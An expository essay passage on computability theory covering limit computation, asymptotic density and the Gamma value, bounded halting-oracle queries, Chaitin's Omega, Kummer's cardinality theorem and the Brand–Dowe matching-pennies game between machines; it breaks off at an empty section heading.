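Trial and error cannot determine, for every program, whether it halts on every input. Suppose a trial-and-error procedure G could. A theorem of Kleene's lets us write a program p that contains G and a copy of p's own text. On input n, p runs G to determine whether p halts on every input, and p halts as soon as G outputs "no" at any stage after n.

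If G settles on "no", then p finds such a stage for every n and halts on every input, so G is wrong. If G settles on "yes", then no such stage exists for large enough n, so p runs forever on those inputs and G is wrong again.

A sequence of trial-and-error machines can determine whether any given program p halts on every input, which no single one can do. Machine m checks only inputs 0 to m. It starts with "no" and changes to "yes" once p has halted on all of them. If p halts on every input, every machine settles on "yes". If the first input on which p runs forever is 57, machines 0 to 56 settle on "yes" and all later machines settle on "no". The right answer is therefore a limit of limits, because each machine's answer settles over time and these final answers settle as m increases.

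Criscuolo and colleagues proved that k repeated limits reach exactly the Δ sets of level k + 1, so each additional limit adds one level of the hierarchy. Schubert had shown only that the sets k limits reach lie no higher than level 2k, and had conjectured that for k above 1 they do not include everything at that level. The theorem confirms his conjecture, since two limits, for example, reach level three but not level four.

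Schubert compares a repeated limit to an ever-growing community of machines, each making its own guesses. With one limit, Criscuolo and colleagues explain, anyone who always acts on the latest guess will be wrong only finitely many times. With two limits, only finitely many machines go on being wrong forever, but no program can combine the machines' guesses into a single sequence that always ends on the right answer. For example, to decide whether a program p halts on every input, we might consult each machine m after it has run p for m steps on each input. If p does halt on every input but, for every m, takes more than m steps on input m, this method wrongly gives the answer "no" every time.

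### Acting by a deadline

The value of an answer that is right eventually depends on whether the person using it can correct a mistake. Suppose an engineer has to decide by noon whether to install a control program that must never halt. By then a machine has run the program for a trillion steps without it halting, so the current answer is "never halts". The engineer knows only that the program lasts for at least a trillion steps. The limit lemma guarantees that the answer will eventually be right, but gives no reason to expect this by noon.

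Choosing the deadline more carefully does not solve the problem. If a computable rule sets the deadline for each program, the procedure is an ordinary program that always halts with an answer, and it must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could correct those answers with a table and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Its only error is to classify a program that halts after the deadline as one that never halts, which is the dangerous error in the engineer's case.

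The guarantee is more useful when the engineer can review the decision every day. She then makes the wrong decision about any given program on only finitely many days, and if the loss from each day's error is bounded, her average daily loss tends to zero. But she cannot generally calculate a bound on her total loss in advance, because such a bound would limit how late the answer can change.

Burgin is more optimistic in *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*. He argues that requiring an algorithm to stop when it gives a result is a prejudice that holds back the development of computers, and that dropping the requirement makes unsolvable problems tractable. The limit lemma supports his claim about which sets become reachable, and he accepts that some problems remain undecidable. But "tractable" is too strong a word for a problem whose answer the user may have to abandon at any moment.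 Computers that run indefinitely, such as servers, are useful because each reply can be used when it arrives, and computation in the limit doesn't guarantee that.

### Agreement on most inputs

Someone who needs an answer now might prefer a procedure that answers each question once and is usually right. To define "usually", take two sets A and B and count the numbers below n on which they agree, meaning that the number is in both sets or in neither. Dividing by n gives their share of agreement up to n. This share may keep rising and falling as n grows, so mathematicians use its *lower density*:

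liminf (as n → ∞) of (how many numbers below n the sets agree on) / n.

A lower density of 0.9 means that for any number below 0.9, such as 0.899, the share eventually stays above that number. Hirschfeldt, Jockusch and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic density and the coarse computability bound*, call a set *coarsely computable at density r* if some computable set agrees with it on positions whose lower density is at least r. The row of bits with halting answers only at the powers of two is coarsely computable at density 1, because a machine that always answers 0 is wrong on a share of positions that tends to 0.

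A procedure could also leave some questions unanswered instead of getting them wrong. Hirschfeldt and colleagues show that if such a procedure is always right when it answers, and answers a share r of all questions, then another procedure can answer every question and be right on a share as close to r as we like. The new procedure picks out a computable set of questions, nearly as large, on which the original is sure to answer, and guesses on the rest. However, the user can no longer tell the reliable answers from the guesses.

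Trial and error is closely related to agreement on most inputs. Any set A of whole numbers can be turned into a problem that is easy on most inputs. For every odd number, the answer is whether 0 is in A. For every number divisible by 2 but not by 4, it is whether 1 is in A, for every number divisible by 4 but not by 8, it is whether 2 is in A, and so on. These groups make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of all whole numbers, so a program that stores the first ten answers is right on at least 1,023 out of every 1,024 numbers in the long run, however hard A is to compute.

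Getting all but a vanishing share of inputs right is harder. Hirschfeldt and colleagues report that some computable set achieves this exactly when A is limit computable. If A has a trial-and-error procedure, a machine can answer for the number m by running the procedure for m stages on the relevant question about A. It then makes only finitely many errors in each slice, and these errors have density zero overall. Conversely, if a computable set is right on all but a vanishing share of inputs, a majority vote over more and more members of a slice settles on the correct answer about A.

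### A machine model in which almost all programs are easy

The halting problem can be easy on most inputs. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove this in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013) for a common model of Turing machine, whose tape is unlimited in one direction and holds only 0s and 1s. A program with n ordinary states and a halt state has 2n instructions, each with 4(n + 1) possible forms, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs. If the head tries to move left from the first square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without counting as halting.

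Their algorithm runs an n-state program on a blank tape for at most n steps. If the program halts or the head falls off the tape before any state has occurred twice, the algorithm reports what happened. Otherwise it gives no answer. The share of n-state programs for which it gives an answer tends to 1 as n grows.

The proof treats the head's movement as a random walk. As long as a program keeps entering new states, its earlier steps don't determine its next instruction, so among all programs that have run identically so far, half move left next and half move right. A theorem of George Pólya implies that a random walk of this kind eventually falls off the end of the tape with probability 1. Half of all programs fall off on their first step. When the number of states is large, about 5/8 have fallen off within three steps and about 11/16 within five. The remaining share shrinks slowly, and about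 1% of random walks last for more than 6,000 steps. But for any fixed number of steps, programs with enough states rarely repeat one, so the comparison with a random walk holds for as many steps as the proof requires.

Almost every program in this model therefore fails before doing anything interesting. The same failure makes much harder questions easy. Suppose the input is a row of 1s. A program whose head falls off has read only finitely many of them, so it will fail in the same way on every longer row. Hamkins and Miasnikov conclude that almost every program halts on only finitely many inputs. No trial-and-error procedure can decide for every program whether it halts on all inputs, but a quick test correctly answers "no" for almost all programs in this model.

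The result depends on how the model represents programs. If the tape is unlimited in both directions, the head cannot fall off the end, so the proof does not work. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether the theorem still holds. For any such model, they prove only that a quick test can decide some positive share of cases. About 13.5% of programs (1/e²) have no instruction that leads to the halt state, so the test can tell that they never halt without running them.

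They also use C++ as a cautionary example. If strings with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program is trivial, and the interesting ones make up a vanishing share. Programmers don't choose their programs at random from all possible strings, so a success rate over all strings is a poor guide to the programs that people actually write and want to check.

### A set that defeats every guess again and again

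Questions can also be arranged so that no computable guess does well. In *The IMP game*, a study of a guessing game between machines, Brand and Dowe (2016) define the *dissimilarity* of two sets as the limit superior, as n grows, of the share of numbers up to n on which the sets disagree. This is the highest level that the share keeps approaching. They show that some Π1 set has dissimilarity 1 from every Σ1 set, whereas the usual diagonal argument guarantees only one disagreement with each Σ1 set.

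The construction uses longer and longer stretches of numbers:

1. List all the Σ1 sets as L0, L1, L2 and so on, by listing the programs that confirm their members.
2. Divide the whole numbers from 1 upwards into stretches, with stretch y running from y! to (y + 1)! − 1. Assign the stretches to the sets in the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each set gets infinitely many stretches.
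3. Build a set S by copying onto each stretch the members of the set assigned to it. S is a Σ1 set, because a program can work out which set to consult and then run the program that confirms its members.
4. Take the complement of S, which is a Π1 set. It disagrees with each Σ1 set on every number in the stretches assigned to that set.

Stretch y contains at least y/(y + 1) of all the numbers up to its end. The set L3, for instance, gets stretches 9, 13 and 18, among others. L3 is therefore wrong on at least 9/10, 13/14 and 18/19, respectively, of all the numbers up to the ends of these stretches.

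For the set in the theorem, the share of right answers from any computable guess swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1, because the guess's exact opposite is also computable and has its own place on the list. On the stretches assigned to the opposite, the original guess is right every time. A machine that tosses a fair coin for each number avoids these swings, because its share of right answers tends to one half with probability 1, whatever the set.

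A machine can get the same set right by trial and error. It first answers that a number belongs to the complement of S, then runs the program that would confirm the number as a member of S, and changes its answer if the program does so. It changes its answer at most once for each number. A machine can therefore be right eventually about every number even when no computable method gives good immediate guesses. Brand and Dowe obtain corresponding results at every level of the hierarchy. They also note that their results hold for any ordering of the inputs, although the set used in the proof changes with the ordering.

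### The Gamma value

These examples concern particular sets. The *Gamma value* of an oracle measures how well the best computable guesses do on the hardest sets that a machine can compute with that oracle. For each set A, let γ(A) be the supremum of the densities at which A is coarsely computable. The Gamma value Γ is the infimum of γ(A) over all sets A computable with the oracle.

A computable oracle has a Gamma value of 1. Hirschfeldt and colleagues show, again using factorial stretches, that every other oracle has a Gamma value of at most 1/2. Given an uncomputable set A, they build a new set by filling stretch n with copies of A's answer about n. If a computable guess at the new set were right on more than half of all numbers, in the lower-density sense, a majority vote within each stretch would give A's answer for all large n, and A would be computable. A computable guess can always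 be right on exactly half of the numbers by answering yes on even numbers and no on odd ones.

The halting oracle has a Gamma value of 0 because it computes Brand and Dowe's set. Hirschfeldt and colleagues prove the same for every oracle that computes a function no computable function dominates. These include all high oracles. Some other uncomputable oracles have the value 1/2, including those that are *computably traceable*. For every function such an oracle computes, a Turing machine can produce a short list of candidates for each value.

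For some years nobody knew whether any oracle had a Gamma value strictly between 0 and 1/2. Benoit Monin proved that none does, so the only possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1. His proof (in *Logic Blog 2016*, edited by Nies, 2017) uses a technique from error-correcting codes. If an oracle has a Gamma value below 0.4, it computes a set Y for which every computable guess has a lower density of right answers below 0.4.

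1. Cut Y into blocks, each short compared with everything before it. Every computable guess must be right on at most about 40% of the bits in infinitely many blocks, or its overall share would stay too high. By flipping every bit of the guess, we find that every computable sequence matches Y on about 60% of the bits in infinitely many blocks.
2. For each block length, choose a large collection of codewords so well spread out that no string differs from more than L of them in fewer than 40% of its bits. A fixed L works for all lengths because 40% is below one half. Now encode any computable sequence of messages as codewords, one per block. From Y, the oracle gives at most L candidates for each message, and the true message is among them infinitely often.
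3. Cut each message into L parts, and let function i take part i of candidate i. One of these L functions must equal every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, we could combine one computable counterexample for each function into a sequence of messages that the lists almost always miss.
4. Lengthen the blocks until each outweighs everything before it, and write out the function's values as blocks of bits. Every computable guess has an opposite, which the function equals infinitely often, so the guess is wrong on infinitely many whole blocks. Longer blocks bring its share of right answers as close to 0 as we like.

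So if an oracle can keep the accuracy of every computable guess below one half, it can also keep it near 0. *Coarse computability, the density metric, Hausdorff distances between Turing degrees, perfect trees* (2021) treats 1 − Γ as the distance between the computable sets and the sets with the same computational power as the oracle. By Monin's theorem, this distance can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

The gap between 0 and 1/2 depends on being able to combine many of the oracle's answers. In *The Gamma question for many-one degrees*, Harrison-Trainor (2016) studies a stricter comparison, in which a machine translates each question about one set into a single question about another and gives the same answer. If we take the worst case only over sets that translate into each other this way, every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs.

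## Emulating a stronger machine from a few of its answers

A Turing machine connected to a halting oracle can compute everything the oracle makes computable, without revising its answers or tolerating errors, because it can query the oracle whenever a halting question comes up. If it loses the connection, it keeps only the answers it has already received. It can still repeat any computation it has finished, since each one used finitely many answers, but a new input may require an answer it doesn't have.

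To emulate the stronger machine, the weaker one would have to compute the same function from this record of answers alone. No finite record is enough for the whole halting problem, because a Turing machine with a stored record is a Turing machine with a longer program. But a short record can settle surprisingly many questions if the weaker machine makes the right queries.

### Settling seven programs with three answers

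Suppose a machine has to find out which of seven programs halt and may ask a halting oracle only three questions. If it asks about three of the programs, it learns nothing about the other four. Gasarch, in *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries*, describes a better method, which Beigel, Hay and Owings discovered independently in the early 1980s. The machine uses its questions to find out how many of the programs halt:

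1. Ask whether at least 4 of the seven halt.
2. If the answer is yes, ask whether at least 6 halt. If it is no, ask whether at least 2 do.
3. Two counts are still possible. Ask whether the number that halt is at least the larger of them.
4. Run all seven programs side by side until that many have halted. The rest never will.

Each of these is a halting question. To find out whether at least four of the seven programs halt, the machine writes a new program that runs all seven side by side and halts as soon as four have halted. It then asks the oracle whether this new program halts.

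With m answers from the oracle, a machine can determine which of 2^m − 1 programs halt, because the number that halt is between 0 and 2^m − 1 and each answer can halve the range of possible counts. Ten answers are therefore enough for 1,000 programs. The answers give the machine only the number that halt, which is 783 in Gasarch's example. To find out which ones, it runs all 1,000 until 783 have stopped, then concludes that the other 217 run forever.

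The machine can get by with fewer questions than programs only if it asks them one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier answers. Gasarch shows that if it had to submit all its questions to the halting oracle together, even 999 would not be enough for 1,000 programs.

### What a false answer does

If a wrong answer from the oracle makes the count too high, the machine runs forever. Suppose that exactly three of the seven programs halt, but the oracle wrongly answers yes to the first question and answers the rest correctly. The machine gets a count of 4 and waits forever for a fourth program to halt. If the count is too low, the machine gives wrong verdicts. Suppose that five programs halt and the oracle's only wrong answer is a no to the first question. The machine gets a count of 3, stops when three programs have halted, and wrongly concludes that the other four never will. In both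 cases, the machine is right about the programs it has seen halt.

Gasarch proves that any method that settles whether n programs halt with fewer than n questions must run forever after some false answers, whatever oracle it uses. Suppose a method always stopped and could settle three programs with two questions. Two answers can come in only four patterns, so a program can try all four and list the method's verdicts, each covering all three programs. Eight verdicts are possible, so some are missing from the list. We can therefore write three programs that compute the list, choose the same missing verdict, and halt or run forever as it prescribes. The method is then wrong about at least one of them, even when the oracle's answers are true.

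A machine that needs only a yes or no can avoid the danger of an endless run. Suppose some method decides a yes-or-no problem with m halting answers. As in the proof of the limit lemma, a machine can imitate this method without the oracle, using provisional answers, until it gets a first output. Later corrections to those answers can change the output at most 2^m − 1 times, so the machine can use its m questions to find the number of changes by binary search. It keeps the first output if the number is even and reverses it if the number is odd. A false answer to one of its questions may lead to the wrong output, but the machine always stops.

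Halting questions all chosen in advance achieve less than the same number asked in turn. *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (Farhat and Didehvar, 2026) recalls a classical result that n questions chosen in advance decide exactly the problems that trial and error solves with at most n changes of guess, when the first guess can be computed from the input. For yes-or-no problems, three halting questions asked in turn can therefore decide exactly what seven asked together can. The paper also gives a problem that a machine with a halting oracle can decide, but for which no program can prepare a complete list of questions in advance.

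### Where the saving stops

Three answers settle seven programs but not eight. Gasarch proves that m answers cannot settle every list of 2^m programs, even if they come from a much stronger oracle. Gasarch's *Bounded Queries in Computability Theory* works through the simplest case, which is one answer for two programs. Suppose some method could always settle two programs with one answer from some oracle. We could run the method twice without the oracle, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. One run must give the right verdict on both programs, though the other may never finish.

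To find out whether a program x halts, we search for a partner program y for which both runs finish and give the same answer for x. That answer is correct because one of the runs is correct. If every program has such a partner, this search solves the halting problem. If some program x₀ has none, we store the one bit that records whether x₀ halts. To find out whether a program y halts, we then pair it with x₀ and wait for a run that gives the correct answer for x₀. Only one run can do this, because x₀ has no partner for which both runs give the same answer, so that run is also correct about y. Either way, a Turing machine could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

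Three answers from a halting oracle are enough to determine which of seven programs halt. For eight programs, Gasarch reports that three answers are not always enough to determine whether the number that halt is odd, even though that is only one bit of information.

The counting procedure also requires a machine that can confirm a yes by itself. Suppose a Turing machine must find out which of ten programs halt on every input. Knowing how many do would not help, because running a program for a finite time cannot confirm that it halts on every input. Gasarch proves that there is no saving for questions at this level, so nine answers from any oracle cannot always settle ten such questions. A machine with a halting oracle could use counting again, because it can confirm that a program runs forever on some input.

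### Storing the answers in one number

Before the connection is cut, a machine can ask how many programs of up to n bits halt. This number takes at most n + 1 bits to store and is enough to determine which of those programs halt. For example, there are 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 bits, and a 21-bit count is enough to determine which of them are halting programs.

Part of the count is useful too. If the machine stores only the first 10 of these 21 bits and replaces the rest with zeros, its count is too low by less than 2,048. It can wait until the number of halted programs reaches this lower count and then guess that the rest will never halt, which makes it wrong about fewer than 0.1% of the strings. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) uses such shortened counts to estimate the wait. With k bits of the count, the wait, in steps, is close to the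 largest number that a program of about k bits can print, which grows faster than any computable function of k.

Each length n needs a separate count, but Chaitin's number Ω combines the information for all lengths. Ω is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. For this probability to make sense, no program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each one ends. The tosses then produce any given n-bit program with probability 1/2^n, and Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt.

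Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* explains how to use the first N bits of Ω to find out which programs of up to N bits halt. At stage K, the machine runs every program of up to K bits for time K and adds up the probabilities of those that have halted. The sum rises towards Ω. Once its first N bits match the stored ones, every program of up to N bits that will ever halt has already halted. If another one halted later, it would add at least 1/2^N and push the sum above Ω.

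Chaitin describes a toy computer on which only three programs halt: 0001, 000001 and 000011. Its Ω is 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64 = 6/64, or 0.000110 in binary. Suppose a machine has stored these six bits, and the programs 0001 and 000011 halt first. The sum is then 5/64, or 0.000101, so the machine keeps running the other programs. When 000001 halts, the sum reaches 6/64 and matches the stored bits. Any further halting program of up to six bits would bring the sum to at least 7/64, which the stored bits rule out.

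A short piece of Ω can therefore settle famous problems. Barmpalias (*Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, 2017) reports that, by one calculation, the first 7,780 bits (less than a kilobyte) of Ω for a particular universal machine contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Barmpalias also reports Tadaki's theorem that the first n bits of Ω settle the halting problem only for programs up to n bits long, give or take a constant.

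A machine with the right bits will eventually extract the answers, but there is no general way to calculate how long it will take. No computable function of N gives an upper limit on the stage at which the first N bits match, because a machine that could calculate such a limit would solve the halting problem without any bits of Ω. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu describe the extraction as computable but "unrealistically difficult".

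Calude and colleagues computed the exact first 64 bits of one such Ω. They used the halting programs of up to 84 bits to get a lower bound on Ω, then proved that the first 64 bits of this bound were correct. But they had to settle many halting questions to do this, whereas an oracle would have supplied the bits without that work.

### Correct tables that no program can produce

For any whole number n, a finite table can list correctly whether each program numbered up to n halts on each input up to n. A program can contain this table and look up the answers. But Edmonds and Gershenson show in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) that no single program can produce the correct table for every n. If one could, we could learn whether program 40 halts on input 75 by producing the table for n = 75 and reading the entry. The same method would work for every program and input,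 so it would solve the halting problem.

A record of an oracle's answers, however compressed, is equivalent to a table of this kind. It covers a finite range, and the machine has no general way to extend it after losing access to the oracle.

A program can still learn each table by trial and error. This learner is an ordinary program, and it differs from a program that computes the table only in that it never stops to show that the table is finished. Edmonds and Gershenson therefore go too far when they conclude from its success that learning is fundamentally different from computation.

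### How a solver's length limits its reach

Suppose a program S of s bits correctly answers whether each program of up to L bits halts. We can write a program P that contains S and a copy of P's own text. P runs S to find out whether P halts, then does the opposite of the answer. S cannot answer correctly about P, so P must be longer than L bits. But P is only a fixed number of bits, c, longer than S, so L is less than s + c.

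If c were 1,000, for example, a solver of a million bits would fail on some program of at most 1,001,000 bits. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* states the bound in this form and warns that it doesn't guarantee the solver will succeed on all smaller programs. Its author expects a Turing machine with 500 states to fall far short of solving the halting problem for all machines with up to 500 states, and would be astonished if it could solve it for all machines with up to 50.

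Some programs come close to the bound. A program that contains the first n bits of Ω and the instructions for using them is only a little longer than n bits, and it determines whether each program of up to n bits halts. No program much shorter than n bits can produce those bits of Ω. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin explains that the bits can be used to find all halting programs of up to n bits, run them, and print something that none of them prints. Any program that does this must be longer than n bits. In one construction from *The Limits of Mathematics*, the instructions for doing this take 1,883 bits, so a program that prints the first n bits of Ω must have more than n − 1,883 bits.

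Adding random bits to a program makes it longer but no better at mathematics, as *Complexity and Intelligence* also points out. Suppose a machine stores n coin tosses in place of the first n bits of Ω. If they form a number above Ω, the sum never reaches it and the machine runs forever. If the number is too low, the machine may stop early and wrongly conclude that programs that halt later never halt. Looking for patterns would not reveal the substitution, because the digits of Ω pass every standard algorithmic test of randomness.

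### Kummer's cardinality theorem

A machine can work out which programs in any finite list halt if it is told how many of them do. It cannot in general rule out even one of the possible counts on its own.

For n programs, the possible counts are the n + 1 numbers from 0 to n. Excluding one would mean printing at most n candidates that always include the right one. The machine may print them one at a time and need not indicate when the list is complete. For the halting problem, a short argument shows that this is impossible. Suppose a method prints at most three candidates for any three programs. Write three programs that each run this method on all three of them:

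- Program 1 halts once the method has printed 0.
- Program 2 halts once it has printed both 0 and 1.
- Program 3 halts once it has printed 0, 1 and 2.

The number of these programs that halt is always the smallest number the method does not print. For example, if it prints only 0 and 2, exactly one program halts. If it prints 0, 1 and 2, all three halt, but the method cannot print any more candidates.

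Martin Kummer proved in 1992 that the same holds for every uncomputable set. If a program can always narrow down how many of n given numbers belong to a set to at most n candidates, the set is computable. Beigel had conjectured this, and Owings had proved it for programs that print their whole list and stop. Kummer and Stephan later extended Owings's proof to the general case. In Gasarch's presentation, the proof for programs that stop works roughly as follows:

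1. Suppose a program gives at most n candidates for any n numbers. Consider all the sets for which its list is always right.
2. Take two of these sets, B and C, and a number z that is in B but not in C. Add z to any n − 1 numbers that are all in B. The count for B is n, so n must be on the list. It cannot be the count for C, because z is not in C. A machine with access to B therefore has at most n − 1 candidates for the count for C.
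3. By repeating this kind of reduction for smaller and smaller n, we can compute C with the help of B.
4. Any one oracle computes only countably many sets, so the program's lists are right for only countably many. These sets are the infinite branches of a computable tree, and any such tree with countably many branches, but at least one, has a computable branch. All the other sets are computable with its help, so they are computable too.

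The theorem also limits when a fixed number of ordinary halting answers can replace a stronger oracle. Suppose ten ordinary halting questions, chosen in advance, were always enough to settle whether a given program with access to an oracle A halts. *Low, Superlow, and Superduperlow Sets* (Gasarch, 2015) gives a proof by Frank Stephan that A would then be computable. For any 63 numbers, the count of those in A has 64 possible values, so it can be written in six binary digits. The six digits would take 60 halting questions, ten for each. As a machine runs the 60 programs in these questions, its record of which have halted can change at most 60 times. The machine therefore produces at most 61 candidates for the count, and by Kummer's theorem this is possible only if A is computable.

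## Learning from a record of right and wrong guesses

An oracle answers every question a machine asks, but a machine that makes guesses may learn only which of them were right. Its opponent may also see which guesses were right and use this to avoid being predicted. Philosophers argued in the 1960s about whether anyone could predict such an opponent, and later work turned the dispute into a game with exact rules. Under one version of the rules, a machine can use the record of right and wrong guesses much as it would use an oracle.

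### The predictor and the avoider

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a person whose strongest wish is to prove a predictor wrong. If the predictor announces a prediction, this avoider does something else. Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret does not help if the avoider has the same information as the predictor and enough time to repeat the calculation. Suppose the information implies that the avoider will turn left. The avoider can work out that the predictor expects a left turn, and so turns right. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

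A bystander who knew about both the predictor and the avoider might try to predict the opposite of whatever the predictor expects. Scriven replies that this fails if the avoider also wants to defeat the bystander and knows what the bystander knows. With n options, an avoider can defeat n − 1 predictors at once by choosing an option that none of them named. The avoider could be a computer, since it is easy to program one to avoid being predicted. Scriven thinks that exact laws could still explain the avoider's choice afterwards, and that his argument refutes only the idea that determinism makes everything predictable in principle.

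Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) identified a hidden premise in this argument, that the predictor and the avoider both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if it had enough time, because otherwise a faster predictor might have succeeded. The avoider needs enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But each has to calculate what the other will do, so the time each needs depends on the time the other has. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other can take. If the avoider can take 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, and the avoider then needs 1,002. No pair of time limits lets both finish. The prediction is right if only the predictor finishes, but the predictor has to guess if only the avoider does.

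Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because it resembles two harmless claims. One is that for any given avoider, some predictor has enough time to finish, and the other is that for any given predictor, some avoider has enough time. Similarly, for machines, every computable sequence has a predictor that gets it right, and for every predictor that always answers, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that it always gets wrong. Scriven needs a single avoider that defeats every possible predictor, and neither claim implies that one exists.

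An avoider with no time limit would meet this requirement, since it could wait until it had repeated the predictor's calculation or found that the predictor could not finish. But if an avoider can have unlimited time, so can a predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the hidden premise would be true. So the premise is false only if both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

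### A game of repeated matching pennies

Brand and Dowe study a game that allows endless calculation and gives it a definite result. One player, the copier, tries to output the same bit as the other player, the evader. The evader tries to output a different bit. Each round works as follows:

1. Both players run their programs on the record of all earlier rounds.
2. A program outputs 1 by halting and accepting the record. Otherwise its output is 0, even if it never halts.
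3. The record gets a 0 if the two bits match and a 1 if they differ. The players see this record but not the bits themselves.

A player's payoff is its long-run share of rounds won. If this share never settles, the payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest levels that the share keeps approaching. A player who can toss a coin in every round can secure half of the rounds, whatever the opponent does. Brand and Dowe ask what happens when each player must instead use a program of some fixed kind, though it may pick the program at random before the game.

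If both players must use programs that always halt, the game has no *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by switching alone. However the evader randomizes its choice of program, some finite list contains that choice with probability 99%. If the list has 1,000 programs, numbered 0 to 999, the copier can store them all and use program d after making d errors. Both players read the same record, so once the copier reaches the evader's program, their bits always match. If the evader's program is on the list, the copier therefore makes at most 999 errors.

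The evader could do the same to the copier by storing a list of the copier's likely programs and reversing their outputs. So whichever player knows how the other chooses can win almost everything, and at least one player always has a reason to switch strategies. Brand and Dowe compare this to a game in which the player who names the higher number wins.

### Why the copier wins when programs may run forever

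If both players may use programs that sometimes run forever, the copier now has a single strategy that wins against every evader. Brand and Dowe call this the game between Σ1 players, because the sets of records on which such programs output 1 are exactly the Σ1 sets. After d errors, the copier runs program number d on the record. If the evader is using program 40, the copier makes at most 40 errors and then matches every bit. When program 40 runs forever, so does the copier, and both outputs count as 0.

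When programs need not halt, a machine can easily list them all, so the copier no longer has to guess which ones are likely. The evader cannot use the reversed strategy, because to reverse an output of 0 it would have to halt exactly when another program does not, and no program can do this in general.

The copier's advantage depends on both players using the same convention for turning a program's halting into an output. If the evader instead output 1 when its program ran forever and 0 when it halted, the evader could run the copier's program and differ from the copier in every round. Brand and Dowe prove the same results for players with oracles, at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Copiers at level Σi can learn to match evaders at level Σi, but not those at level Πi.

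### Matching a sequence beyond the learner's level

A Σ1 learner can do much better against an evader that plays a sequence fixed in advance. Brand and Dowe show that it can match any Π1 sequence on a share of rounds that approaches 1. One such sequence has a 1 in round i if program i never halts and a 0 if it does. The learner cannot compute these bits directly, because it would again have to halt exactly when another program does not.

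Instead, it gives up some rounds of guessing to find out whether programs halt. In such a round, the learner runs a program and outputs 1 if it halts. If the program never halts, the learner's output is 0. In the next round, the learner starts afresh with a longer record, which shows whether its output matched the sequence's bit. If it already knows that bit, it can work out its own output and therefore whether the program halts.

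The learner needs few questions because it can use the counting procedure, in which m halting answers are enough to determine which of 2^m − 1 programs halt. Suppose it has the next three bits of the sequence, 1, 0 and 1, and needs the seven bits after those, which depend on whether seven programs halt.

1. In the first round, the learner runs all seven programs side by side and halts if at least four of them halt. The record shows a match. The sequence's bit was 1, so the learner's was also 1, and at least four programs halt.
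2. In the second round, it tests whether at least six halt. The record again shows a match. The sequence's bit was 0, so the learner's was 0, and the answer is no.
3. In the third round, it tests whether at least five halt. The record shows a mismatch. The sequence's bit was 1, so the learner's was 0, and the answer is again no.
4. Exactly four programs halt. The learner runs all seven until four have stopped, and concludes that the sequence has a 0 in those four rounds and a 1 in the other three.

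The learner now has the next seven bits in advance. It matches the first three and uses the last four rounds for questions about the following 15 bits. In that block of 15 rounds, it uses 5 for questions, a third of the total. In a block of 1,023 rounds, it uses only 11, or about 1%. It may fail to match in question rounds, but their share of all rounds tends to zero.

The learner does not need to know which Π1 sequence it faces. It can try the possible programs one by one, moving to the next whenever it plays a bit it has worked out and that bit is wrong. It may follow a wrong program forever, but only if that program gives the right bit in every round where the learner plays a worked-out bit, which is good enough.

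To start, the learner needs two known bits for each program it considers, and it has to guess them. Brand and Dowe reserve pairs of rounds for these guesses, placed at the square numbers so that they take up a vanishing share of the game. If the learner guesses at random and tries each program k times, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^k, which is over 94% for k = 10. A learner that tosses coins during the game can keep returning to each program and succeeds with probability 1. Because it starts afresh each round, it has to store its tosses in the record. It plays random bits in some extra rounds, which makes the pattern of matches in those rounds random, and later reads this pattern and uses it as its guesses.

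### Why the learner needs randomness

No learner that follows one fixed program can match every Π1 sequence in this way. For any such program, Brand and Dowe take the sequence whose bit in round k is the opposite of what the program would guess in that round if all its earlier guesses had been wrong. The program gets the first bit wrong, so it gets the second wrong too, and so on forever. This is Putnam's construction applied to the record of right and wrong guesses. The sequence is Π1 because it has a 1 exactly where a particular program fails to accept.

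Someone who knows the learner's program chooses the whole sequence in advance. A learner that tosses coins is safe from this trick because it tosses them after the sequence is fixed. Brand and Dowe point out that this is a concrete task that a machine can do only if it has random bits.

### The limits of this method

The same method works for some sequences that are neither Σ1 nor Π1. It is enough that each bit depends on the answers to at most c halting questions, for some fixed c. For example, c = 2 for a sequence that has a 1 wherever exactly one of two given programs halts. The learner then uses c times as many rounds for questions, but those rounds are still a vanishing share of the game. The number of halting questions per bit can even grow during the game, if it grows slowly enough.

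Brand and Dowe conjecture that no Σ1 learner can match every limit computable (Δ2) sequence on a share of rounds approaching 1, but they leave the question open. A variation on their dissimilarity theorem supports the conjecture. A machine with a halting oracle can build a sequence from the same pattern of stretches, assigning each stretch to a Σ1 learner instead of a Σ1 set. The oracle lets the machine work out each earlier round of the assigned learner's game, including rounds in which the learner never halts. The machine can therefore compute the learner's next bit and write the opposite. Each learner is then wrong in nearly all rounds up to the end of each of its long stretches. The sequence is limit computable because a machine with a halting oracle prints it.

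Choosing a learner at random does not help, because the same sequence defeats them all. If a learner tosses coins during the game, the machine can write the bit the learner is less likely to output, which keeps the learner's expected share of matches close to one half or lower at the ends of its stretches.

Some learnable sequences are not limit computable, although Brand and Dowe suggest that all of them are. If a sequence is 0 everywhere except at the powers of two, a learner that always plays 0 matches it in almost every round, however hard the bits at those positions are to compute. The construction above does not show exactly which sequences Σ1 learners can match.

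### Who scores a run that never ends

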